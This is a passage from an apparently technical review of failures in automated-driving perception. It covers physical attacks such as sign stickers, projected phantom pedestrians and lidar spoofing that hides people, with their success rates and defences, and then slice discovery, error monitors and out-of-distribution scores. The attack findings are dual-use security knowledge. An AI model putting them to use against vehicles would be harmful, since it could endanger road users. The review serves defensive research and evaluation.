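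A detector has the harder job of finding the sign in the whole picture. *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) reported that detectors of the time resisted these stickers. Eykholt and colleagues soon extended their method to a detector, and *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) showed that altered speed-limit signs could consistently mislead a commercial car's sign reader in real driving. *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019) put a dotted sticker on the camera instead of the sign. This leaves the street unchanged, so an ODD description of the street could not record the sticker.

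Eykholt and colleagues compared their stickers with a clean sign, but not with a sign that carried ordinary graffiti. The experiment therefore shows that some graffiti-like patterns make the classifier fail, but not how often real graffiti does.

### Dirty roads and projected pedestrians

Lane-keeping software steers by the lane it detects in the camera image. *Security of Deep Learning based Lane Keeping System under Physical-World Adversarial Attack* (Sato, Shen and colleagues, 2020) describes a road patch designed to look like dirt. In preliminary tests, the patch made a state-of-the-art lane-keeping system leave its lane in as little as 1.3 seconds, and drivers can need that long just to react. A 1.8-metre-wide car centred in a 3.6-metre lane would reach the line in that time by drifting sideways at about 0.7 metres per second.

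A road-surface attack on steering is harder to design than a sign attack, because the steering changes what the camera sees next. A pattern that works in one frame moves the car, and it must also work from the new position. *Dirty Road Can Attack* (2020) accounts for this dependence in attacks on systems that steer continuously. An ODD description might record that a road surface is dirty, but it would not record the shape of the dirt.

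Other attacks need no computed pattern. *MobilBye* (2019) used a drone with a projector to show a false speed-limit sign to a Mobileye 630 PRO, a driver-assistance unit, in a car moving through a city. The unit reported a limit of 90 km/h on a 30 km/h road. When shown 21 speed limits that do not exist, it ignored 15, but it read 88 as 80 and both 180 and 190 as 110.

Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues (2020), in *Phantom of the ADAS*, tested whole cars. They projected a picture of a pedestrian onto a closed road in front of a Tesla Model X travelling at 29 km/h, and the car braked to 23 km/h. In another test, a roadside television showed a stop sign for half a second during an advertisement, and the Tesla stopped in the middle of the road. According to *The State of AI Ethics Report (January 2021)* (2021), the shortest effective displays lasted 0.42 seconds for the Tesla and 0.125 seconds for the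 Mobileye unit, which a driver could easily miss. The Tesla braked for the projected pedestrian even though the figure had no depth and the car also had radar and ultrasonic sensors. A system that ignored the camera whenever the other sensors disagreed would risk hitting real people.

*PHANTOM* (2025) used pictures drawn in distorted perspective, which look like solid objects from one position. In the CARLA simulator, at 20 to 50 mph (32 to 80 km/h), the attack succeeded every time within 7 to 8 metres in both sun and cloud. In the evening and at night it succeeded 50 to 100% of the time within 4 to 7 metres. Success depended heavily on a few metres of viewing distance and hardly at all on the change from sun to cloud, which an ODD description records. At 80 km/h a car covers eight metres in about a third of a second, which is too short to stop for the illusion or check it. *Experimental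 Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) includes a test on a real platform in which a projector throws false lane lines onto a track for eight seconds while the vehicle drives.

### False lidar echoes

If a pulse from another laser reaches a lidar 100 nanoseconds after the lidar fires, the lidar treats it as an echo and records a point 15 metres away, whether or not anything is there. An attacker can use such pulses to add points that form a false object or to scatter the points from a real one.

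Nearly all the early research used the older 16-beam Velodyne VLP-16. *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen* (Sato, Hayakawa et al., 2023) extended it to nine lidars. On the VLP-16, the researchers could inject more than 6,000 false points from up to ten metres away, while imitating a car just ahead takes only about 2,000. An attacker with that much control can make the detector register a car without exploiting any weakness in it. The researchers measured point injection on seven of the lidars, and could produce a shape of their choice only on the VLP-16. Most newer lidars randomise the timing of their pulses, and one marks its pulses with a code. Manufacturers added these features to prevent interference between lidars, but they also make it very hard for an attacker to predict when a pulse will register as an echo.

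To test detectors, the researchers added a false car up to 14 metres ahead in a recorded street scene and scattered its points by the amounts they had measured. The table gives the share of attempts in which one detector design, PointPillars, reported the false car after training on different datasets.

| Training data | Regular pulse timing (VLP-16) | Random timing (average of five lidars) |
|---|---|---|
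| Apollo (Baidu's driving software) | 88% | 10% |
| Waymo | 100% | 16% |
| KITTI | 100% | 30% |
| Lyft | 100% | 90% |
| nuScenes | 100% | 100% |

The street, the false car and the detector design were the same in every row, but random timing strongly protected the version trained on Apollo's data and did not protect the one trained on nuScenes. The versions trained on Lyft and nuScenes data would report a car from as few as ten lidar points. The nuScenes version may do this because that dataset's lidar is sparse, so its training data include many distant cars with only a few points each. This sensitivity is useful on an ordinary road, where a sparse cluster of points may be a real car.

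An attacker can remove an object without controlling individual points. A rapid stream of pulses can send the object's points to random distances, so the detector finds no shape. In an outdoor test, Sato and colleagues hid five real cars from Apollo's detector for more than ten seconds. The lidar with coded pulses lost only about a hundred points to this attack.

Those tests took place at short range. Sato, Suzuki and colleagues (2025), in *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, built a roadside device that tracks a moving car from 110 metres away. On a private road, a car with a Livox Horizon lidar drove at up to 60 km/h past a person standing two metres from the lane. Higher speed did not weaken the attack, and at 60 km/h it hid the person at least 96% of the time until the car was 20 metres away, which is the car's braking distance at that speed,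 excluding reaction time.

Against a Hesai AT128, a lidar that codes its pulses, a modified attack succeeded every time at 60 km/h until the car was 40 metres away, but only 50% of the time between 20 and 30 metres. With no attack, the detector in this test found the person only 49% of the time at that distance. If the researchers counted every miss as a success, ordinary misses could account for the whole 50%.

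These figures describe a lidar and a detector on a moving car, and the test did not make the car steer or brake. Sato and colleagues tested the complete system on a small automated vehicle running Autoware, an open-source driving program. The vehicle failed to detect a mock car and crashed into it at 5 km/h, a speed the researchers chose to avoid damage. According to *SoK* (2025), a survey of sensor attacks, lidar spoofing can cause a collision only if the system relies mainly on lidar when it combines its sensors, the attack continues without gaps, and the object is close. A car that gives a camera equal weight might brake in time.

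Lidars also help a car find its position on a map. In tests on ground vehicles, *SLAMSpoof* (2025) caused position errors of more than 4.2 metres, wider than a typical lane, in three common localisation programs. Streets with many distinctive features gave some protection against this attack because the software had plenty of genuine points to match. *D-SLAMSpoof* (Nagata, Koide and colleagues, 2026) overcame this protection with false points that change over time, greatly increasing the attack's success rate in urban areas and indoors. The attribute "urban" therefore indicates much less protection against the new attack than against the older one.

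### Four commercial cars

Attacks on published networks do not establish whether the same attacks work on cars that people can buy. Attackers do not know a manufacturer's network, so they design a pattern against a public one and hope that it also works on the manufacturer's. In the laboratory tests, patterns sometimes carried over between separately trained copies of a network.

For *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024), Wang, Xie and colleagues borrowed or rented four 2023 and 2024 car models from leading brands. They drove each car at 8 km/h towards stop signs and 25 mph signs on the roof of a car park. The signs carried patterns from three published attacks, including that of Eykholt and colleagues, designed to keep the car from detecting the sign at all. The team prepared each pattern with two public detectors, which gave 30 combinations of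 pattern, sign and car, and tested each three times.

The attack failed every time in 28 of the 30 combinations and succeeded every time in the other two, for an overall success rate of 6.67%. The original papers reported an average of 51.6% on unfamiliar networks. Both successes involved stop signs and the same model of car. One used the method of Eykholt and colleagues, which had carried over to other networks only 18.9% of the time in the original tests, so this car was more vulnerable to it than the academic networks were. Another attack, with a published success rate of 89.8%, failed on all four cars.

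Wang and colleagues estimated that their sample represents at least a third of the sign-reading systems sold in the United States in 2023. That estimate is generous because it counts all sales by five brands, while the team tested one model from each of four. But four cars are enough to show that one vehicle can miss an altered sign that another detects in the same light on the same roof, even though an ODD description of the roof would apply equally to both.

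This is probably partly because most of the cars keep signs in memory. The researchers showed each car a sign for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past the place where it had been. Three of the four cars still reported the sign, and kept it in memory until they had passed its position, however long that took. An attack therefore needs to work only once to create a false sign for such a car, but to hide a real sign it must work at every moment when the car could have recognised it.

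Suppose an approach contains m such moments, and the attack works at moment i with probability fᵢ. The chances of success are then

hidden sign: f₁ × f₂ × … × fₘ

false sign: 1 − (1 − f₁)(1 − f₂) … (1 − fₘ)

With a 0.5 probability of success at each of five moments, an attacker hides the sign 3% of the time but creates a false one 97% of the time. An average over single frames would give 50% for both. The researchers applied the formula to stop-sign attacks in which the attacker fully knows the network, using their own outdoor measurements and assuming speeds of 25 to 35 mph (40 to 56 km/h).

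| Hiding attack | Success in an average frame | Success over the whole approach |
|---|---|---|
| Eykholt and colleagues | 56.8% | 6.6% |
| A method from 2019 | 87.1% | 45.1% |
| A method from 2022 | 47.5% | 5.2% |

The pattern of Eykholt and colleagues worked almost perfectly beyond 20 metres but only 10% of the time between 5 and 10 metres. If a system remembers the signs it has recognised, its correct readings at that closer range are enough to defeat the attack.

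Memory cannot be the whole explanation, though. The fourth car no longer reported a sign that had been hidden for 20 seconds, the shortest time tested, yet it still resisted all six patterns. Wang and colleagues propose memory as one major factor and don't identify the others, because the manufacturers' software is secret. The formula may also understate the danger, because it multiplies the probabilities as if the moments were independent, when a pattern that works in one frame will probably work in the next.

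The low speed also matters because a slower car has more moments in which it could memorise the sign. The researchers model the number of moments as m = d/(v·t), where d is the distance at which the car can first detect the sign, v is its speed and t is the time it needs to memorise the sign. If d is 30 metres and t is one second, a car has about 13 moments at 8 km/h and just over two at 48 km/h. An attack that works 90% of the time at each moment would then succeed 24% of the time at the lower speed and 79% at the higher one. By this model, the same cars might do worse on a real street than they did on the roof.

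### Defences

Sign memory makes a car safer when it briefly fails to see a sign, although it was not designed as a defence. It also makes the car more vulnerable to a false sign flashed on a screen. Wang and colleagues calculated that the 2019 method would create a false stop sign 87.6% of the time when the attacker knows the network, about twice its success rate at hiding a real one.

Nassi and colleagues developed a check for projected signs that uses four small networks to examine the brightness, surface, surroundings and apparent depth of each detected sign. A fifth network combines their outputs. The check recognised 99.4% of projected signs at a threshold that raised no false alarms in the test, and across seven sign detectors it cut the attack's success rate from about 90% to less than 1% on average. The training and test images came from the same night drives, with projections on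 nine surfaces. The results are therefore weak evidence about daylight, or about a sign inside an advertisement on a bright screen, where the surface is smooth and the light is normal for a billboard.

The lidar defences have a shorter record. The 2023 flooding attack removed at most about 20% of the points from two lidars with coded pulses. The modified version that Sato and colleagues presented in 2025 removed 96% from one and 100% from the other. Manufacturers cannot simply lengthen the codes, because extra pulses mean more laser light, which could harm people's eyes, and would use power that the lidar needs for range.

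Later defences look for evidence outside the point cloud. Nagata and colleagues compare the lidar's estimate of the car's movement with readings from the car's inertial sensors, which a laser cannot reach. In their tests, this detected the spoofing and limited the drift in position. *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks* (2026) uses the full light signal, before the lidar reduces it to points. Earlier countermeasures did not prevent failures such as missed pedestrians, because jamming turns the point cloud into nearly random noise from which no software can recover the scene. Defences that use only the detector's usual input seem to have the same limit as the detector.

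### Pictures, graffiti and chance

All these experiments show that perception can fail on inputs within attribute cells that a developer could truthfully call covered. But a computed pattern, like a laboratory adversarial example, comes from a search, so its success does not show how often a car will meet such an input by chance. None of the crashes and recalls described earlier involved a known attack.

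Projected figures are different because no search produces them. The Tesla braked for an ordinary picture of a person, and such pictures are common on buses, shop windows, vans and billboards. Nassi and colleagues give photographs in which a standard detector marks people in advertisements as real pedestrians. *bAdvertisement* (2022) hides road signs in printed advertisements to make driver-assistance systems react. Similar images also occur without any attack, such as a film poster with a stop sign in it or, in some countries, the stickers on the backs of lorries that show the lorry's own speed limit. The taxonomies list signs and pedestrians but not pictures of them.

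Developers can estimate this kind of risk. In an invented example, a fleet passes 10,000 pictures of people a day and its detector classifies 2% of them as pedestrians. If the other sensors and tracking software reject 95% of those, ten false alarms a day remain, and a few may cause hard braking in traffic. A test team could measure every number in that calculation by driving past advertisements. It could also add "picture of a person" to its list of attributes.

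Such an estimate isn't possible for computed patterns, because their frequency depends on what people decide to do. A sticker pattern that appears on no road this year could appear on a thousand signs next year if somebody publishes a printable file. This increase couldn't be predicted from records of past driving, and it would change the error rate in the cell even if the network, the streets and the weather stayed the same.

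Security engineers therefore use judgement instead of frequencies. In *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations*, Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner (2026) assign a medium likelihood to attacks that place a crafted object in the scene or put a sticker on a vehicle to make it look like empty road, because the attacker must get physically close. They rate the overall risk as high because the result could be a crash. Carmakers usually analyse accidental hazards and deliberate attacks under separate standards. Pavlitska and colleagues propose combining the two analyses because the same sensitivity to small changes in the input can cause both kinds of failure.

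## Searching test data for failures that no listed attribute explains

A developer with a large labelled test set already has thousands of failures and must work out what they have in common. The usual approach is to look for weak slices, which are subsets of the test data that share some property and on which the network's error rate is well above average. The shared property has to be something other than the failure itself, because otherwise the set of all failed images would count as the weakest slice and explain nothing.

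Developers search for weak slices in two main ways. In an attribute search, people list properties in advance and label every test image with them, and a program compares error rates across the values and their combinations. This method finds only weaknesses that the listed properties can describe. In a cluster search, a program groups images that a neural network represents in similar ways and picks out the groups with many errors. This method isn't limited to listed properties, but a person or a language model must then try to name each group.

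### Subgroups inside a single label

Some of the clearest evidence that averages hide weak subgroups comes from medicine. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) use the term hidden stratification for unrecognised subgroups within a labelled class. For example, the label "lung cancer" covers several kinds of tumour that look quite different. They measured the effect in three ways and found performance gaps of up to 20% on clinically important subgroups.

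In schema completion, an expert writes a fuller list of subgroups and labels the test images accordingly. One network detected 98.1% of 643 hip fractures on X-rays. A radiologist then labelled the fractures by type, and the labels showed that the network had detected 91.1% of the cervical fractures and 90.0% of the subtle ones. By these figures it missed about twelve fractures, about seven of them cervical, although only 13% of the fractures were cervical.

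In error auditing, an expert looks through a network's mistakes for a pattern. A radiologist who audited a chest X-ray network noticed that many of the collapsed lungs it missed were in patients without a chest drain. A drain is the usual treatment, and it was visible in 80% of the test X-rays that showed the condition. The network scored 0.94 on cases with a drain and 0.77 on cases without one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It had learned to recognise the treatment, much as a pedestrian detector can learn to recognise pavements, so it did worst on the untreated patients, who were in the most danger.

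The third technique is a cluster search. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues grouped the test images by the network's internal activity and compared a group with many errors to one with few. On the chest X-rays, 84% of the images in the low-error group showed drains, compared with 17% in the high-error group, so a person looking at both would probably have noticed the difference. On X-rays of arms and legs, the search failed to separate the subgroups, although the network's scores for them ranged from 0.76 to 0.98.

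Grouping a driving test set by ODD attributes is a form of schema completion, so it can also miss subgroups that are not on the list. A list of diagnoses would not have revealed the problem with chest drains, because a drain is not a diagnosis. Error auditing can find unlisted subgroups, but it depends on what the auditor notices and easily misses rare ones.

### Searching a list of attributes

Few driving datasets record what each pedestrian is wearing or how old they look, and labelling hundreds of thousands of people by hand is expensive. *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions* (Gannamaneni, Rao and colleagues, 2025) uses CLIP, a network trained on images paired with text, to do the labelling. The method has five steps.

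1. Choose the attributes. For pedestrians these were gender, age, skin colour, clothing colour and blur, from an expert taxonomy, with occlusion added where the dataset records it.
2. Crop each pedestrian from the image and let CLIP choose the best-fitting value of each attribute, such as "bright" or "dark" clothing.
3. Check 60 crops per value by hand to estimate how often CLIP is right.
4. Correct the measured error rates for CLIP's mistakes.
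5. Run a search program, SliceLine, that ranks every slice defined by one or two attributes. The ranking favours slices with high error rates and many members.

The correction matters because wrong labels mix two groups of images and so hide the difference between them. Let a be the tested network's error rate on images that CLIP labels "hat", and b its error rate on the rest. Let p be the share of the "hat" images that really show a hat, and q the share of the rest that really show none. If CLIP's mistakes are unrelated to the tested network's mistakes, the error rate on real hats is

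(a·q − b·(1 − p)) / (p + q − 1)

With a = 0.33, b = 0.04, p = 0.5 and q = 0.99, the corrected rate is 0.63, almost twice the measured rate. When p + q is close to 1, the labels carry almost no information and the method discards the slice. The method assumes that the two networks err independently, which was not always true in the experiments.

Gannamaneni and colleagues first tested the method on CelebA, a collection of 202,599 celebrity portraits whose hand-made labels for 40 attributes let them check the results. They used a general image classifier that should have answered "person" for every portrait and did so for 94.4% of them. The seven weakest slices that the search returned all included the attribute "wearing hat", probably because the classifier treated the hat as the main object and answered "artifact". The table gives four of the seven.

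| Slice | Error with CLIP's labels | Corrected error | Error with the hand-made labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hat, female | 38% | 61% | 69% |
| Hat, no beard | 33% | 69% | 51% |
| Hat, young | 34% | 54% | 50% |
| Hat, not bald | 32% | 51% | 44% |

The correction overshot in six of the seven slices, which Gannamaneni and colleagues consider safer than undershooting. It also removed a misleading slice, people with hats and pale skin, that would otherwise have ranked first. CLIP labels pale skin badly. All seven slices reflect the same finding, that the network has trouble with people in hats, and the search could find this because hats were on the list of attributes.

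They then applied the method to three networks that detect or outline people in street and railway scenes. They left out people who occupied few pixels, partly because CLIP cannot label them reliably and partly because size would have dominated the search. *Do Not Forget the Obvious* (2026) lists distance, occlusion, crowding and visibility as known causes of errors in pedestrian detectors. In each dataset, one property appeared in at least four of the five weakest slices.

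| Test data | Recurring property | How often CLIP's label for it was right | Corrected error for people with it | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BDD (streets, many at night) | Not blurry | 48% | 12.6% | 5.7% |
| Cityscapes (streets) | Dark skin | 55% | 5.9% | 1.5% |
| RailSem19 (railway scenes) | Young | 42% | 86.6% | 64.4% |

Each of these properties is also the one that CLIP labelled least accurately in that dataset, which casts doubt on the results. The correction divides by p + q − 1, which for blur on BDD is 0.48 + 0.71 − 1, or 0.19, so it magnifies small differences about fivefold. If the detector missed 7% of the people labelled sharp and 5% of those labelled blurry, the corrected rate for sharp pictures would be 12%. Raising or lowering the 0.48 by its stated margin of 0.06 would change the result to 11% or 16%. A search that ranks slices by corrected error will therefore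 tend to pick out the properties with the worst labels. Some of the weaknesses may still be real, such as the BDD slice that combined sharp pictures with dark clothing, which is plausible at night. But a developer should check these slices with hand-made labels before collecting new training data for them.

### Clusters and the names people give them

Gannamaneni and colleagues also ran three cluster searches on the same portraits and compared the top result of each with the five weakest slices according to the hand-made labels. They measured overlap as the number of images in both slices divided by the number in at least one of them. The overlap was 0.13 to 0.24 for DOMINO, 0.31 to 0.32 for Spotlight and 0.11 to 0.16 for SVM FD. They interpret this low overlap as a sign that the cluster searches may be finding weaknesses outside the dimensions listed in the ODD. They state that their own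 method can find weaknesses only in its predefined dimensions.

A simpler explanation for part of the low overlap is that an attribute slice contains every portrait with a hat, including the many that the network got right, while a cluster search collects mainly failures. Spotlight's top slice was 92% failures. Even a cluster of exactly the failures among people with hats would overlap with the hat slice only as much as the slice's error rate, which was 0.44 to 0.69 for these five. Given that limit, Spotlight's overlap of 0.32 looks more like a mixture of hat failures and other failures than a separate discovery. Spotlight does not describe its slices, so what the other failures have in common is unknown. DOMINO's top slice held 64% of all the network's failures, which is probably too many for a single cause, and one of its automatic descriptions was "a photo of the vocalist person". SVM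 FD gave a better description, "a photo of a person wearing a hat".

People might supply better names. Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, tested this with 15 computer science students with machine learning experience. The network detected everyday objects such as trains, skis and broccoli in photographs. Each student saw 12 slices of 20 images and, for each slice, described the kind of picture on which they thought the network did badly. Some slices came from DOMINO, some from a similar method called PlaneSpot, and some were random samples of failures. Three students saw each slice.

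All three people wrote equivalent descriptions for only 25% of the slices from the two methods, and all three disagreed for 30%. In one case where they agreed, they wrote that the network missed broccoli on pizza. The researchers then looked for more photographs that matched each description and ran the network on them. They counted a description as correct if accuracy on those photographs was at least 20 percentage points below the average for that object. They found enough photographs to judge 136 of the 180 descriptions.

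| Source of the slice | Correct descriptions |
|---|---|
| Random failures | 35% |
| PlaneSpot | 49% |
| DOMINO | 73% |

Only DOMINO's advantage over random failures was statistically significant. The students also marked how many of the 20 images matched their description, but this number was almost unrelated to whether the description was correct. Among descriptions that matched at least 15 images, 60% were correct, compared with 61% overall for the two methods.

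A description can fit every image in a slice without explaining why the detector failed on them. Suppose a detector misses 5% of all pedestrians and also 5% of those with umbrellas. In a test set with 1,000 pedestrians carrying umbrellas, it misses 50, and a cluster search may well put 20 of them into one slice because they look alike. Anyone describing that slice would write "pedestrians with umbrellas", which fits all 20 images, although umbrellas make no difference to the detector. Finding the error requires testing the detector on pedestrians with umbrellas that the search did not pick.

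### Causes and stand-ins

Even a slice with a confirmed high error rate can have a misleading name. People with dark skin in Cityscapes may stand in darker parts of the picture, or CLIP may label anyone in shadow as having dark skin. If shadow were the actual cause of the errors, a developer who added more photographs of people with dark skin might improve nothing.

*Assessing Systematic Weaknesses of DNNs using Counterfactuals* (Gannamaneni, Mock and Akila, 2023) proposed a test of whether a property causes a weakness that takes little computation. The test pairs each person who has the property with the most similar person who lacks it, judged by all the other recorded properties, and compares the network's results within the pairs. The paper used 24,424 pedestrians simulated in CARLA, a driving simulator that records each pedestrian's distance, visible share, pixel count, size and position.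 It tested whether the 3D character used for a pedestrian affected the network's score, which was the overlap between the person's predicted and true outlines, from 0 to 1.

The network did worst on characters 9 and 23. They scored 0.18 and 0.20 lower than character 26, the best one, so a developer who looked only at the averages would have treated them alike. After matching, character 9 scored 0.03 higher than character 26, while the gap for character 23 grew to 0.24. The network had trouble with the situations in which character 9 appeared, and with character 23 itself. Results for character 4, another strong character, supported this explanation for character 9. Character 4's pedestrians scored 0.41 on average in situations similar to character 9's, and 0.60 in the rest. Adding more training pictures of character 9 would probably have wasted money, whereas more of character 23 might have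 helped.

This test can rule out only recorded causes. If character 23 wears a coat that blends into the simulated walls, the comparison will still identify the character as the cause, because the simulator's records do not include contrast with the background. Gannamaneni, Mock and Akila also checked how well the recorded properties predicted the score. Matching on the best single property narrowed the spread of score differences by 13%, and each additional property narrowed it by less. Two pedestrians who agreed on every recorded property could still get quite different scores from the network, even in a simulator with a full record of distance and visibility.

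### Sentences instead of tags

Some failures depend on a relation between two things. The man in the grey coat is hard to detect because the shutter behind him is also grey, and neither "grey coat" nor "grey background" captures that by itself. *GH-ESD* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) replaced the list of attributes with sentences, such as "bicycle partially occluded by a person" or one describing a dumpster that looks like a truck.

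In their method, a large language model uses general knowledge and captions of sample images to propose sentences that describe likely difficulties. A vision-language model then scores how well each sentence fits each object, from 0 to 1. The program keeps a sentence if the detector's error rate rises with the score. Scoring all the objects, including those the detector handled correctly, guards against the umbrella problem. The test is lenient because it uses the steepest rise in any stretch of the ranked objects, and some stretches may contain as few as five. A stricter version, which used rank correlation and corrected for the number of sentences tested, gave nearly the same overall quality (0.78 against 0.77, where 1 is perfect).

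To compare methods, Zhang and colleagues built a benchmark, GESD, from about 12,000 photographs of everyday scenes, streets and faces. Three computer vision researchers studied the errors of four object detectors and a segmentation network and wrote 42 descriptions of error slices. Annotators then spent 1,500 hours matching objects to the descriptions. On the detection part, GH-ESD's 102 sentences covered 90% of the expert slices, and 74% of the sentences were relevant to one. HiBug2, a method that combines tags, produced 3,666 combinations that covered 71% of the slices, and 36% of the combinations were relevant. The language model that judged relevance had also written GH-ESD's sentences, so it may have favoured them. GH-ESD's lead was smaller, 0.73 against 0.63, on a separate measure that compares the selected objects with the annotators' choices.

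The repair experiment is stronger evidence that the method's sentences capture real weaknesses in the network, whether or not they name the exact cause. After the method identified partly hidden bicycles as a weakness, the researchers retrained a detector with extra weight on such images. Its score for bicycles, out of 100, rose from 27.2 to 33.6, while ordinary further training on bicycle images raised it only to 28.6.

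GH-ESD could probably test "pedestrian whose clothes match the wall behind them" if the language model generated that sentence. But it doesn't test sentences that are never generated, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the set of generated sentences may be incomplete.

### Predicting errors from readable conditions

If readable properties explain a network's failures, they should also predict failures on new images. Salvi, Trapp and Weiss (2025), in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, trained a monitor that warns when a detector is likely to miss an object and explains its warnings with rules. The rules are fuzzy, meaning an image can match a rule to some degree. Each rule centres on a typical example, such as a clear day on a city street with a given image contrast, and predicts either reliable or unreliable detection.

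Training on 6,127 images from BDD produced ten groups of conditions, and the detector was unreliable in two of them. Salvi and colleagues wrote the result as an ODD description in the form ISO 34503 recommends. It permits clear, overcast, partly cloudy and snowy weather on city streets and highways at any time of day, with two exceptions. One excludes clear nights on city streets at a brightness of 18.167, a contrast score of 2.18 and a clearness score of 0.12. These three numbers describe the recorded image, so no passenger or city council could tell from the street whether they apply. Weather, road type and time of day alone could not separate the unreliable group, because other clear nights on city streets remain permitted.

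They compared the fuzzy monitor with other predictors, including a small neural network whose reasoning people cannot read. Every trained predictor received the same eight inputs: weather, scene, time of day, brightness, clearness, contrast and two yes-or-no labels for blur and low contrast. None received the image, so the comparison does not fully measure how much performance is lost by making a monitor readable. The table gives the results on new images within the permitted conditions, as shares of all those images. The last column is calculated from the other figures.

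| Predictor | Detector errors caught | Detector errors missed | False alarms | Alarms that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 20.2% | 19.4% | 23.6% | 46% |
| Naive Bayes | 18.5% | 29.0% | 20.8% | 47% |
| Decision tree | 19.3% | 22.1% | 20.6% | 48% |
| Neural network | 3.3% | 44.2% | 5.0% | 40% |
| Fuzzy rules | 1.8% | 39.7% | 1.4% | 55% |

The detector missed something in 40 to 48% of these images, depending on the row, so an alarm that is right about half the time is hardly better than chance. The fuzzy monitor did slightly better, but it raised an alarm on only about 70 images and missed more than 95% of the errors. When the test counted only missed objects in the car's path, the monitor caught none. Salvi and colleagues argue that the gain was small because the ODD description had already removed the unreliable conditions, and they value the monitor's low rate of false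 alarms. But the detector still missed objects in over 40% of the remaining images.

The unreadable neural network did no better with the same inputs, so readability did not visibly worsen the predictions here. The inputs are the more likely limit, since eight facts about the weather, the road and the overall image seem to reveal little about whether a detector will miss a particular car. One study with one detector cannot settle this, and a fair test of whether readability worsens predictions would need another predictor that takes the image as input.

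### Naming features inside a driving network

Researchers can try to name what a network computes rather than group its failures. Their main tool is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to express the first network's internal activity as a combination of a few features from a large set. If each feature responds to one thing, people can name a feature by looking at the images that activate it most strongly.

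In 2026 several teams applied this tool to end-to-end driving models, which plan a path directly from camera images. *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues, 2026) found that features in a single-camera model fell into four groups, which matched left turns, right turns, slow or stopped straight driving, and fast straight driving. The groups recovered the intended route with 98.3% accuracy. It is not surprising that the features reflect the intended route and the model's own past motion, because the model receives both as inputs. The image alone accounted for 14.3% of the variation in the features, and combinations of the image with the other inputs accounted for another 18.5%.

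Gagvani and colleagues also edited images so that only a traffic light or a stop sign changed, and certain features responded consistently. This is stronger evidence that a feature's name is right than a set of similar pictures, because the researchers changed the thing named and saw the feature respond. When they increased or reduced individual features, the planned path, its curvature or the braking shifted predictably. In *Driving the Wrong Way*, Motzkus and Bernhard (2026) used the tool to repair models without retraining them. They suppressed features that they associated with errors, and the models became better at avoiding collisions, staying on the drivable area and obeying traffic lights.

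Both studies concern how a model plans, and a driving model can respond properly to stop signs in general but miss a particular one. Naming a feature also still depends on human judgement. Motzkus and Bernhard do it by looking at the images that activate the feature most strongly, which resembles the task on which Johnson's students often disagreed. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical account of deep learning, warns that people over-interpret such features and that no general theorem guarantees the recovered set is complete. *Improving Sparse Autoencoder with Dynamic Attention* (2026) reports that some learned concepts had unclear visual patterns and that others, such as "baby" and "cute girl", responded to much the same part of an image.

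### The share of failures that words explain

The portrait test gives a rough estimate of how many failures a well-named slice can explain. The classifier failed on about 11,300 portraits, and about 4,300 of these (38%) were in the broadest hat slice, people with hats who are not bald. The classifier was right more often than wrong within that slice, so a hat indicates a higher risk of failure but does not separate the failures from the successes. Outside the slice, the classifier failed on 3.6% of the portraits, and weaker slices may account for some of those failures. This was also an easy case, with large, centred faces and reliable labels.

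These studies give no comparable figure for driving. The labels behind the pedestrian slices were wrong about half the time, and GESD cannot provide one because of how it was built. To get a clean benchmark, Zhang and colleagues replaced every prediction outside the 42 expert slices with the correct answer, which removed all the errors that the experts had not named. A high score on GESD therefore shows that a method finds the failures people can describe, but not how many other failures there were.

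People's descriptions have thus identified real groups of failures, and the evidence is best where researchers checked the description against something new: a radiologist's labels for chest drains, new photographs for the students' descriptions, or retraining for the half-hidden bicycles. A developer could measure how many failures no confirmed description covers by counting all the missed pedestrians in an ordinary driving test set, subtracting those in slices that further images had confirmed, and publishing the remainder.

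## Benchmarks of detectors for unfamiliar inputs

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the usual proposal for dealing with failures that nobody has described in advance. Software in the vehicle measures how much each input differs from the training data and raises an alarm if the difference is too large, so that the car can slow down, stop or hand over to the driver. If the software flags an armchair on the road this way, nobody has to list "armchair" as an attribute.

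Tesla's degradation detection checks only for poor visibility, and the fuzzy rules of Salvi and colleagues use only human-readable facts about an image. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detectors usually use the network's internal activations instead.

### How the scores work

An OOD detector computes one number for an image, a pixel or a lidar point and flags the input if that number passes a threshold. The simplest score uses the network's confidence. A classifier produces a raw value, called a logit, for each class it knows, and the softmax formula turns the logits f₁ to f_K into probabilities that add up to 1:

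pᵢ = exp(fᵢ) / Σ exp(fⱼ)

The detector flags the input if the largest probability is low. But softmax keeps only the differences between logits. Suppose a network knows the classes road, car and pedestrian. Logits of 8, 2 and 1 give "road" a probability of 0.997, and so do logits of 2, −4 and −5, although every value in the second set is lower. The energy score keeps that information:

E(x) = −log Σ exp(fᵢ(x))

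It is −8.0 for the first set and −2.0 for the second, and a higher value indicates a less familiar input.

A third score measures distance. The layer before the logits represents each input as a list of numbers, its features e(x). From the training data, a developer computes the average features μ of each class and the covariance matrix S, which records how the features vary together. The Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class is

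d(x) = min over classes of (e(x) − μ)ᵀ S⁻¹ (e(x) − μ)

A deviation adds more to the score in a direction where familiar data vary little. If two uncorrelated features have standard deviations of 1 and 10, a deviation of 5 adds 25 to the score in the first and 0.25 in the second.

The fourth score is reconstruction error. A second network learns to rebuild the features of ordinary scenes from a small stock of patterns, and it should rebuild unusual features badly. *Reconstruction-Guided Dual-Branch Learning for LiDAR Anomalous Object Detection* (Jiang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) uses six such patterns for lidar data. It applies the Mahalanobis formula to the error rather than measuring only its size, because an error of ordinary size can still have an unusual composition.

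### What the measures count

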